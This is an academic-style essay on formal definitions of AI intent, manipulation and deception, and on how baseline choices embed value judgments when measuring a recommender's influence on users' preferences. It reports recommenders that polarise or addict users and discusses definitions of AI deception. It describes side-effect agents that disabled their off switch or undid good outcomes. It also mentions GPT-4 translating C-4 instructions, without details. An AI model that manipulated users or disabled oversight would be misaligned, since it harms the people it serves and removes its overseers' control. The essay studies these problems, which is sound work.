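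A policy that always offers comedy earns only 0.5 on average, because drama fans don't watch. If drama fans were guaranteed to watch, this policy would earn 1, as much as the addictive policy. So a recommender that follows the addictive policy intends drama fans to watch. Comparing the addictive policy with one that always offers drama gives the same result for comedy fans.

The helpful policy earns 1 too, so by the same arithmetic, a recommender that follows it also intends everyone to watch. Honest and dishonest booksellers likewise both intend to sell you a book. Intent to cause a behaviour therefore can't distinguish helping people from manipulating them.

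The two policies differ in their means, which the diagram has no variable for. Suppose an engineer adds a variable for craving, which addictive content produces and which makes people watch whatever is on. If drama fans were guaranteed to have the craving, the comedy policy would earn 1. The recommender therefore intends the craving when it follows the addictive policy, but not when it follows the helpful one, which produces no craving. The test now distinguishes the two policies, but only because the engineer thought of craving and already regarded it as a bad way to keep an audience.

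Another comparison doesn't need the extra variable. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical viewer who isn't tempted by addictive content and so watches only what matches his preference. The helpful policy would still earn 1 from this viewer, while the addictive policy would earn nothing. They use this viewer only to explain what an intervention is, but the comparison resembles the one Kasirzadeh and Evans make when they ask how a recommender would behave if its recommendations never changed anyone.

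### Why the sets have to be small

Without the requirement that $Y$ be as small as possible, an agent would count as intending every side effect. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and no single reason would be enough. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. She would keep her money if all four outcomes were going to happen anyway, but she would also keep it if only the first three were. The smallest $Y$ therefore leaves out the newsletter, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

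Keeping $W$ small also excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching whatever the recommender has offered. Guaranteeing that he "watches" would change nothing in those settings, so they drop out of $W$, and the recommender doesn't intend him to "watch" in his sleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can imply the opposite. If a sleeping viewer brings the highest reward, that is the best result the recommender considers possible, so the only viewing it intends is by a sleeping viewer. This is strange, because that is the one case it can't influence.

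Ward and colleagues prove that their definition never has this problem. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Actual causation refines the idea that a cause is something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but Suzy still broke it. The formal definition counts her throw as a cause because, if Billy's behavior is held fixed at not throwing, the bottle wouldn't have broken without it.

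The phrase "in its own model" also matters, because an agent's model can be wrong. Suppose a man sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model of the world, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

### Where intent and incentive differ

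Ward and colleagues also prove that the path test for instrumental control incentives applies to intent. A tutoring program that scores higher when a pupil knows more can therefore intend to improve the pupil's knowledge, just as a feed can intend to change Ines.

For particular numbers, though, control incentives and intent can differ. Suppose a feed's sensational headlines tire Ines of the news but still earn the most clicks. The feed has a control incentive over her tiredness, because it would do better if she stayed fresh. But it doesn't intend to tire her, because calmer headlines would be no more attractive if her tiredness were guaranteed. This result seems right, and the intent definition specifies a direction of influence, which the incentive definition doesn't.

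In a harder case, Ines clicks immigration stories with probability 0.6 at first and 0.8 after seeing five. A feed rewarded for the whole month's clicks shows her immigration stories every day and earns 23 clicks, five more than if her interest had never grown. But the same policy would still be best if her interest were going to grow whatever the feed showed her. Under the test, the growth is therefore a side effect, even though the feed gains clicks from it and may be able to predict it.

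### Which alternatives count

The result also depends on the reference set. In the original example, Ines clicks immigration stories with probability 0.4 at first, and a month of them gets 22 clicks, compared with 15 for a month of varied stories. Suppose the month of varied stories is the only alternative in the set. It would still get 15 clicks if her interest in immigration were guaranteed to grow, because that interest doesn't make her click varied stories more. Since 15 is less than 22, the feed doesn't count as intending to change her interest, even though immigration stories are worth showing only because of that change.

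Now add another alternative, five days of varied stories followed by twenty-five of immigration stories. Ordinarily this earns

$$5 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 0.8 = 20.5$$

clicks. If her interest were guaranteed to grow in the first five days, as it does under the feed's actual policy, it would earn $5 \times 0.5 + 25 \times 0.8 = 22.5$, which beats 22. The feed now does intend to change her. Her interest and the immigration stories earn clicks only in combination, so the intention shows up only if some alternative also makes use of her interest.

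Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that doing nothing is often a natural alternative. It would fail here too, because a feed that shows Ines nothing gets no clicks however interested she is. Including every alternative can also give the wrong answer under their definition. In their example, Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, so the five schools alone form a smallest set and Daniel appears not to intend to support the clinics. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the right answer, that he intends to support both.

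They also allow the set to include what society regards as the moral choice. In another example, a man saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. He intends only to save a life if his choice is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to spare his shoes if it is compared with saving both people. Likewise, comparing an addictive feed only with no feed would leave out whatever the company gained by not offering a better one.

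But someone worried about addictive content can't just compare the policy that recommends it with the helpful policy. In the comedy and drama example, both policies earn 1, so the inequality holds before anything is guaranteed. The smallest set is then empty, and the recommender intends nothing under this definition. Ward and colleagues adopt the idea of a reference set from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner but don't give a rule for choosing it.

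### Side effects in criminal law

Criminal law has long dealt with people who foresee a harm without wanting it. Ashton draws on it because he expects courts to judge algorithms by existing precedent before legislatures write new laws. The law distinguishes direct intent, where the result is the person's purpose, from oblique intent, where the person knows the result is a virtually certain side effect. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb goes off. In England, oblique intent can be enough for a murder conviction.

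The definition by Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent, as they acknowledge, so by their test the bomber doesn't intend to kill the passengers. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes additions to the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and to a related one. Ashton assesses the side effect in the world where the agent's plan succeeds, so that a bomber can't excuse himself by using an unreliable bomb.

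If intent includes oblique intent, a feed whose model predicts that Ines's interest will grow could intend that growth even when it would have shown her the same stories anyway. This seems a better conclusion if the stories are radicalising her. But tutors also foresee that some lessons will bore their pupils, and nobody would call that manipulation. Criminal law avoids this problem because each crime is defined by a prohibited result. For preferences, someone would have to specify which changes are prohibited, and delicate state is a problem because nobody trusts the designers to do that.

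Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result needn't be likely. For example, an assassin who hits his target with a very long shot intended to hit him.

The last condition is the difficult one. Carroll and colleagues summarise it as requiring that the result benefit the system, but in Ashton's wording, an agent aims at a result if it desires the result or had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. The aircraft bomber could have left his bomb at home, which he knew was less likely to kill the passengers. By this wording he directly intended their deaths, so the distinction between direct and oblique intent disappears. Ashton defends the condition by arguing that courts can't observe people's thoughts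 and do infer their aims from their choices. The condition also means that the feed with the sensational headlines intends to tire Ines if it can predict her tiredness, even though her tiredness reduces the clicks it gets.

The foresight condition can exclude too many cases of influence. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained by Q-learning estimated the value of each recommendation without predicting how its users would change. Ashton notes that such "model-free" algorithms may not predict results, though he thinks they plan implicitly. On a strict reading of the condition, the recommender did not intend to polarise its users, even though it learned to do so every time.

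A company could also prevent its system from having intent by training it on a path-specific objective, which removes the path that intent requires. The company may still know that the stories change her. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. This doctrine, called wilful blindness, would apply more naturally to the company than to its feed.

### Recklessness

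Some writers argue that manipulation does not require an intention to manipulate. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to intend some aim and be reckless about how she achieves it. The recommender fits this description well because it intends people to watch, and its reward does not favour satisfying them over addicting them. Michael Klenk's criterion also depends on a system's indifference to its means.

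In criminal law, however, recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A recommender with no representation of addiction isn't conscious of that risk, even figuratively. Ashton adds that engineers may find recklessness harder to prevent than intent, because someone outside the system has to decide which risks are acceptable and rank the possible harms by severity. These decisions are harder when a system has many users. If a feed has a 0.1 per cent chance of seriously harming each user and these chances are independent, the chance that it harms at least one of 1,000 users is 63 per cent. Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend solely on a state of mind, as the EU did by including the words "objective, or the effect" in its ban on manipulative AI.

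### Inferring intent from behaviour

All these definitions refer to what a system expects or wants, which is hard to find out for a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their test that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. If $M$ is the environment and $\Gamma$ gives the policy that the system would adopt in any version of that environment, the system behaviourally intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

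$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma\left(M_{Y_{\pi} \mid W}\right),$$

again with the smallest possible sets. The observer doesn't need to know the system's reward. For example, if a chatbot flatters a customer until it learns that he has already bought the product, and then stops, the sale was probably a reason for the flattery.

Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original under two demanding conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it finds the best policy under every possible intervention on its environment. It must also choose one policy over another only when the chosen policy earns strictly more. A recommender that picks addictive content over equally profitable helpful content, for example, fails the second condition.

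They applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. An agent trained on the standard version, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the agent's behaviour, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course when the coin was guaranteed, which showed that it had intended to get it.

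This fits what most people would say about the two agents. But a system that fails to adapt may not recognise that its goal has already been met, and the assumption of robust optimality rules out this possibility. Ward and colleagues also couldn't check every set of outcomes, so they conclude only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent's behaviour.

### GPT-4 and the translation

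Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

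In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user toward "monkey" and then moved on, so the test also detected an intermediate goal.

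The test gave the wrong result in the last demonstration. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so according to the test, it had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, they say, the test may have been right.

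As this case shows, a sentence in a prompt that guarantees an outcome, unlike an intervention in a causal diagram, also carries other information, and a model may react to that instead. It would help to add a control prompt in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused then, the refusal would be no evidence about what it had intended. The ambulance example needs the same check, because an ambulance on its way guarantees an outcome but might also change which advice is best.

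Later work examines whether language models have the beliefs and goals that such tests presuppose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can safely guess at animals' motives, such as feeding and mating, while researchers disagree about what drives, if any, a language model has. The best evidence that someone means to deceive is an action that contradicts what they claim to believe. A model that only talks can contradict itself, but an observer can't easily tell which statement reflects its belief. The paper suggests that systems that take actions may be better test subjects than chatbots.

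In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models can usefully be described as having beliefs. They inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models can usefully be described this way. This makes it more reasonable to apply a definition that refers to a system's beliefs, but intent also depends on what the system is trying to achieve, which the test doesn't measure.

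### Deception

According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that a deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally for agents in a shared causal model. Agent A deceives agent B about a claim if A intentionally causes B's decision, B believes the claim, the claim is false, and A doesn't believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true.

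The last condition excuses honest mistakes, but it doesn't require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. A feed with no beliefs about crime can therefore deceive Ines with an invented crime report if it intends her to click and her click depends on believing the report. If it shows her accurate reports of plane crashes to keep her from flying, it deceives her only if she comes to believe something false, such as that flying is unusually dangerous this month.

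Other definitions put more weight on patterns of behaviour and benefits to the system. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title bases its definition on the theory of animal signalling, and describes deceptive systems as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit them. Biologists can apply that theory to a harmless fly that looks like a wasp without assuming that the fly intends to deceive.

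These definitions are easier to apply to a trained system, and the word "systematically" rules out cases where a single story happens to mislead readers. They are less clear about regular side effects. Suppose lurid but accurate crime stories get clicks because they are exciting, and also lead readers to overestimate how common crime is. The feed systematically produces false beliefs while pursuing clicks. But if readers would click just as often with an accurate idea of the crime rate, the false belief isn't among the reasons for the feed's policy, so the feed doesn't intend it under the test by Ward and colleagues.

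## What value judgments does the choice of baseline contain?

To measure how much the feed has changed Ines, the company has to compare her with an Ines whom it hasn't changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the comparison explicit. They define influence relative to an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if

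$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is everything in her mind at time $t$ that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. The formula is exact, but it doesn't settle what a news feed does when it does nothing. It might show an empty screen, or it might list stories in the order they appeared.

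Suppose the company scores Ines's interest in immigration from 0 to 10. She starts the year at 5 and is at 6 after six months with the recommender. Suppose the company also knows, though no real company could, that she would have been at 7 with randomly chosen stories and at 4 with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts she follows.

| Baseline | Her interest under the baseline | Measured influence of the recommender |
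|---|---|---|
| Her interest in January | 5 | +1 |
| Random feed | 7 | −1 |
| Chronological feed | 4 | +2 |

Figures like these could easily arise in an election year. Many stories in the catalogue are about immigration, and a random feed includes them in the same proportion. The accounts Ines follows mostly post about football. The recommender therefore shows her fewer immigration stories than the random feed would, but more than those accounts would.

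All three differences are correct, and more data wouldn't reconcile them. A campaigner could say that the recommender had raised Ines's interest by two points, and the company could reply that it had lowered it by one. The choice matters even more if the company trains the feed to reduce the measured difference, because whoever picks the baseline then also picks the direction in which the feed pushes her. Penalising distance from the random baseline rewards the feed for raising her interest from 6 to 7, while penalising distance from the chronological baseline rewards it for lowering her interest to 4.

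### What it means for the feed to be absent

In a footnote to their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues list four things that the absence of a recommender might mean: random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Researchers have used all four. Carroll and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that the chronological feed is probably the most common choice in studies of "algorithmic amplification", which measure how much a platform's ranking boosts some content over the rest.

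Users can understand a chronological feed, and a company can build one. But it gives the most space to whoever posts most. A campaign office that posts every hour gets twenty-four times as much of Ines's screen as a friend who posts once a day. Calling this feed neutral means accepting posting frequency as a fair way to divide her attention.

A random feed instead favours whoever supplies the most content. If a lobby paid for ten thousand articles against immigration, their influence on Ines's preferences would count as "natural". A recommender that filtered those articles out would then score worse than one that passed them on.

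A competitor's recommender is a sensible baseline for someone choosing between two apps, but a lenient one for testing manipulation. If every platform had moved its users from 4 to 6, comparing any two platforms would show no influence.

If the baseline is having no platform, the company would have to guess what Ines would do instead. She might read a newspaper or talk to her neighbours. She might also open a rival app, which would make this baseline the same as the previous one.

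### Switching feeds off and on

Field experiments can measure some of these comparisons. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. Compared with people who kept their accounts, those who deactivated became less polarised about political issues, knew less about the news and reported somewhat higher well-being. Relative to having no Facebook, then, Facebook made people both better informed and more polarised, but the experiment doesn't show whether that trade-off is good.

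The experiment also took only a few people off Facebook, while their friends, newspapers and politicians kept using it. A world without Facebook would be a different baseline, which no experiment on individuals can create.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) used the chronological baseline in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation or political knowledge.

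By this measure, the ranking had a large influence on how people spent their time and no detectable influence on their politics. A company that protected only political attitudes would therefore approve the ranked feed, while one that also protected people's time might not. The ranked feed wasn't a fixed point of comparison either. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking during the study, so the comparison was with an unusual version of the feed.

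Switching a ranking off may also have a different effect from switching it on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching it off for people who had been using the ranked feed had no comparable effect.

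Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so their chronological feeds were full of activists' posts. This could also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect, since their experiment only switched the ranking off. However, users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had chosen their own feeds before it began, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

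Because of this asymmetry, even "a chronological feed" can mean two different baselines. Suppose Ines has reached 6 with the recommender and follows a dozen commentators she found through it. If the company now switches her to a chronological feed, she may well stay at 6, in which case an experiment would find no influence. The 4 in the table is where she would be if she had used the chronological feed from the start and never come across those commentators. To choose between these baselines, the company has to decide whether to treat the accounts she follows as her own or as part of the effect it is trying to measure.

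### Is the natural course worth keeping to?

Even if everyone agreed on what Ines would have become without the recommender, the company would still need a reason to keep her close to that outcome. In their survey, Carroll and colleagues ask what happens if users' natural shifts would have made them more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised.

This problem already appears in the original simulation. Carroll and colleagues found the drift under reinforcement learning potentially concerning, and asked what it would mean if the preferences lay on a political axis. On such an axis, the drift toward the other attractor under the random recommender would also be a drift toward one side, and the penalty would favour a recommender that suited people who had drifted that way. The random recommender did leave users more spread out, which may be a good reason to prefer it, but then the value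 at stake is diversity, which the company could measure directly.

Adaptive preferences give another reason for doubt. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't have. Such a preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, even if nobody has manipulated her. Perhaps, without the feed, Ines would have ignored politics because she had concluded that people like her have no say in it. If the feed shows her a neighbour who won a council seat, and she becomes interested, a penalty based on her natural course counts her new interest against the feed.

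The simulated users resemble Elster's fox in that they drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Their natural preference shift is therefore an adaptation to the catalogue, just as their shift under any other recommender is an adaptation to that recommender. The economic model behind the simulation treats this drift as a kind of choice, whereas the fox changes without meaning to. Some philosophers also defend adaptive preferences. But the estimator uses only the resulting clicks, so it would not distinguish a considered change of mind from a resigned one.

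Carroll and colleagues used the random feed only as a stand-in for their ideal, the omniscient user. A random feed keeps the recommender from steering the user, but preventing steering and informing the user are different goals, and they can conflict. A recommender that picked the most accurate and useful stories for Ines might bring her closer to what she would think if she knew everything, but it would also take her further from what she would think after reading random stories.

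The omniscient user is a difficult ideal because what she wants for herself may differ from what she would want for the actual user. Philosophers who explain a person's good in terms of full information have had to choose between the two. On Peter Railton's account, roughly, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. An Ines who had read everything would have no use for a news feed, so her own interest in immigration stories might be zero, but she might still advise the real Ines to read about a new law that affects her job. Carroll and colleagues use the omniscient user's own preferences, so in this case their baseline would put Ines's interest in immigration stories at zero despite that advice.

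Connie Rosati has objected to such accounts that taking in so much information could change a person profoundly, leaving it unclear why the changed person's verdict should have authority for her earlier self. The issue doesn't arise in the 2024 formalism, which includes only states of mind that some policy could produce. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people may aspire to states that no policy could produce.

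Another objection, raised by Carroll and colleagues, is that if the company scores recommendations by Ines's natural preferences, it gives up on helping her develop better ones than she would have developed alone. They also consider a stricter rule, under which the system maximises the person's satisfaction without causing any departure from the natural course. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

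A system that scores its actions by a person's natural preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet he would come to hate it. If the assistant does nothing, Derek keeps his ambition. So an assistant that scores its actions by the preferences he would naturally have had does best by making him a poet, which leaves him with very different preferences and unhappy with his life.

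### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who study robots and game-playing agents met several of these problems earlier, in a setting where nobody's politics were involved. A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for such changes from the agent's reward:

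$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They tested different baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty for this. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, so the safety penalty made the behaviour worse.

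Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A feed interferes with Ines in the same way when it steers her back to football after a friend has interested her in refugees.

The inaction baseline avoids interference, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, but it causes a different problem, called offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, an agent that rescues it receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. With several of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break.

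Natural preference shifts are a version of this baseline, with a random feed instead of inaction, and they could also produce offsetting. Suppose Ines believes a false rumour that her hospital will stop treating local people, and with a random feed she would have kept believing it and enjoying stories about it. The recommender shows her a correction because she is likely to click on it, and she stops believing the rumour. If the recommender is rewarded for showing her what she would have valued with the random feed, it can gain by convincing her of the rumour again.

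Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it later. Some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks several steps later. To catch these, they compare two simulated futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing from then on. In their tests, this baseline caused neither interference nor offsetting. Farquhar and colleagues use similar defaults, which start again from the current state at each decision.

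The stepwise baseline is also flawed, because it does not penalize an agent for harm when the default would be at least as bad. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats is no worse than a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it and has no reason to be careful. Similarly, the recommender is not penalized for upsetting Ines if the default feed would have upset her as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but say that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

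The stepwise baseline penalizes the feed once for moving Ines from 5 to 6 but not for keeping her there, while the inaction baseline keeps penalizing the feed until it has undone the change. For people, unlike the vases in gridworlds, the right choice also depends on whether an interest becomes a person's own after she has lived with it for a while, however she came by it. An experiment that switches off the ranking for existing users implicitly takes the stepwise view, because it starts from users whose interests the ranking may already have changed.

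### Which traits to protect

Choosing a baseline also requires choosing which variables it applies to. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences in their recommender simulation, but not users' loyalty, which determines how often they visit.

Leaving loyalty unprotected is reasonable for a shop but more questionable for a feed. In the simulation, users become more loyal when they click, with no distinction between loyalty due to good service and loyalty due to habit. If Ines used to spend twenty minutes a day on the app and now spends three hours, a system with this objective could try to increase her time further, and she might care about those hours much more than about the change in her reading. The company also earns money from visits. A version of the method that protects loyalty would be just as easy to write down, though the system might earn much less.

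Other boundaries are harder to draw, even for someone with no commercial interest. Carroll and colleagues observe that the usual techniques for learning what people want also pick up their moods, biases, false beliefs and hunger. For example, a person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want her assistant to serve her another one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in her preferences, but distinguishing the two requires a theory of which influences on her choices are temporary.

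Ines might click on eight stories about a visa bill during the week and ignore the ninth on Friday. Losing interest in immigration and tiring of one bill look much the same in the click logs. If the company counts both as preference shifts, it will flag a feed for showing her as many stories as she wanted. If it counts only the loss of interest, it has decided that tiredness is harmless, although a feed that exhausted people until they stopped following politics might do real damage.

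### How to measure distance, and how much it should cost

The measure of distance determines which departures from the baseline matter most. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalising all changes with penalising only losses, a choice that applies to almost any measure.

In a gridworld, the "relative reachability" measure can define a loss without specifying which states are good. It counts the states that an agent could have reached from the baseline but now can't, or can reach only more slowly. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has already broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

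Something similar might work for Ines. The company could penalise the feed for making her old interests harder to return to, for example by leading her to drop every football account she follows. Barrier-to-Exit, the measure used in the study of Amazon's book recommendations, has a similar aim. This approach is attractive because nobody has to say whether football is better than politics. But it assumes that keeping options open is good for people, and someone who has given up gambling may be glad that going back would be hard.

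Penalising only losses can also give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. In a gridworld where the switch could stop the agent before it reached its goal, agents penalised only for losses disabled it under the inaction baseline, while agents penalised for every change left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising every change can hinder desirable changes, so their tests don't settle which penalty is better. They also note that people care more about keeping some states within reach than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. For Ines, that would mean choosing whom to ask, and asking them how many points of interest in football are worth one point of interest in politics.

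The overall weight of the penalty matters as much as the baseline, and the two interact. Suppose a feed could move Ines's interest to any level $x$ and would earn one unit of reward for each point. The company subtracts $w$ times the squared distance from a baseline $b$, so the feed maximises

$$x - w(x - b)^2,$$

which is greatest at $x = b + \frac{1}{2w}$. With her January interest of 5 as the baseline and a weight of 0.5, the feed takes her to 6. With the chronological baseline of 4 and a weight of 0.25, it also takes her to 6. A company that announced a strict baseline could therefore cancel it out with a light penalty. With the random baseline of 7, no weight, however heavy, would bring her below 7.

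Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a separate measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designers really wanted. This works in a gridworld because everyone knows that the agent should leave the sushi alone. Farquhar and colleagues say they couldn't supply such a measure for their recommender simulation because they didn't know what desirable behaviour toward users' preferences would be.

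Carroll and colleagues give equal weight to users' current, initial and natural preferences. They describe combining several standards as a hedge against uncertainty about how bad a change in preferences is. Equal weights are an obvious choice under that uncertainty, but they still imply that Ines's present wishes deserve one third of the say in what she reads. An adult reader might object to that, though a parent choosing books for a child might accept it.

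### Harm in place of distance

A company could reply that distance is the wrong thing to measure, since a change matters only if it leaves Ines worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal definition along these lines. It builds on a philosophical account that the survey by Carroll and colleagues also cites, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In simplified form, the expected harm of action $a$ compared with a default action $\bar a$ is

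$$E\left[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\right],$$

where $U$ measures how well things go for the person. The calculation compares each person with her own counterfactual before taking the average. If a feed makes half its users two points better off and the other half two points worse off, its average effect is zero but its expected harm is 1.

The definition also answers the objection about improvement, because a feed that makes Ines better off than the default does not harm her under this definition. But it needs $U$, a ranking of outcomes for Ines, and Farquhar and colleagues introduced delicate state for cases where nobody trusts the designers to write such a ranking.

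Measuring harm also requires a baseline. Suppose each extra point of interest in immigration lowers Ines's well-being by one point, because the stories keep her awake. The recommender does no harm compared with the random feed, since it leaves her one point better off, but it leaves her two points worse off than the chronological feed would.

Philosophers who write about harm have a standard puzzle about defaults. A man buys golf clubs as a present for a friend, then decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say that the man failed to benefit him, not that he harmed him. This answer assumes that the default is for the friend to receive nothing. For a news feed, the corresponding question is what a company owes its users. If the company has a version of the feed that would let Ines sleep but keeps one that earns more, it harms her only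 if the version that would let her sleep is the default.

### How far the researchers hid these judgments

The researchers acknowledge these value judgments. In their survey, Carroll and colleagues write that the value-ladenness of the methods based on natural shifts and delicate state is "hidden behind some of the design choices". Micah Carroll was a lead author of that survey and the first author of the paper on natural shifts, so he is partly criticizing his own work. He and his coauthors had already asked in the earlier paper what "naturally" means. Farquhar and colleagues list moral choices among the limitations of their method. Carroll and colleagues also say that when inaction is especially hard to specify, developers should be even more cautious about influencing people.

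Carroll and colleagues claim less than some of these objections assume. They offer safe shifts only as a cautious way to flag possible problems. Even without a theory of manipulation, a random feed may be a good enough comparison to show that a new recommender is doing something odd. They also point out that ordinary recommenders already embody the judgment that changes in users' preferences deserve no penalty. A company that trains only for clicks makes that judgment without publishing it, so readers have nothing to dispute.

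The defence is weaker when the flag becomes a training objective, because a penalty changes what millions of people see and nobody investigates each case, whereas a flag raised too often wastes an investigator's time. The equal weights in the 2022 experiments may be harmless in a simulation, but a company that copied them would be basing a decision about its users on a default setting.

The words "natural" and "safe" also obscure some of the value judgments in the baseline, and the researchers' caveats don't fully correct this. Both words imply approval, so an engineer who reads that a feed causes a small departure from natural preferences will probably take it as good news. Carroll and colleagues say in their abstract that penalised recommenders can avoid manipulative behaviour. More specifically, they showed that in a simulated world, such recommenders chose items that suited users' initial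 preferences and their preferences under a random feed. This description is more useful because readers can see which comparison to argue about.

A company could make these judgments easier to contest by reporting its results against more than one baseline and naming each. If a feed moved people in the same direction whether the baseline was their starting point, a random feed or a chronological feed, a critic would have trouble attributing the result to the choice of baseline. For Ines, the company would have to publish +1, −1 and +2 and explain which one it had trained the feed to reduce.

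## Can consent or a test of method replace the baseline?

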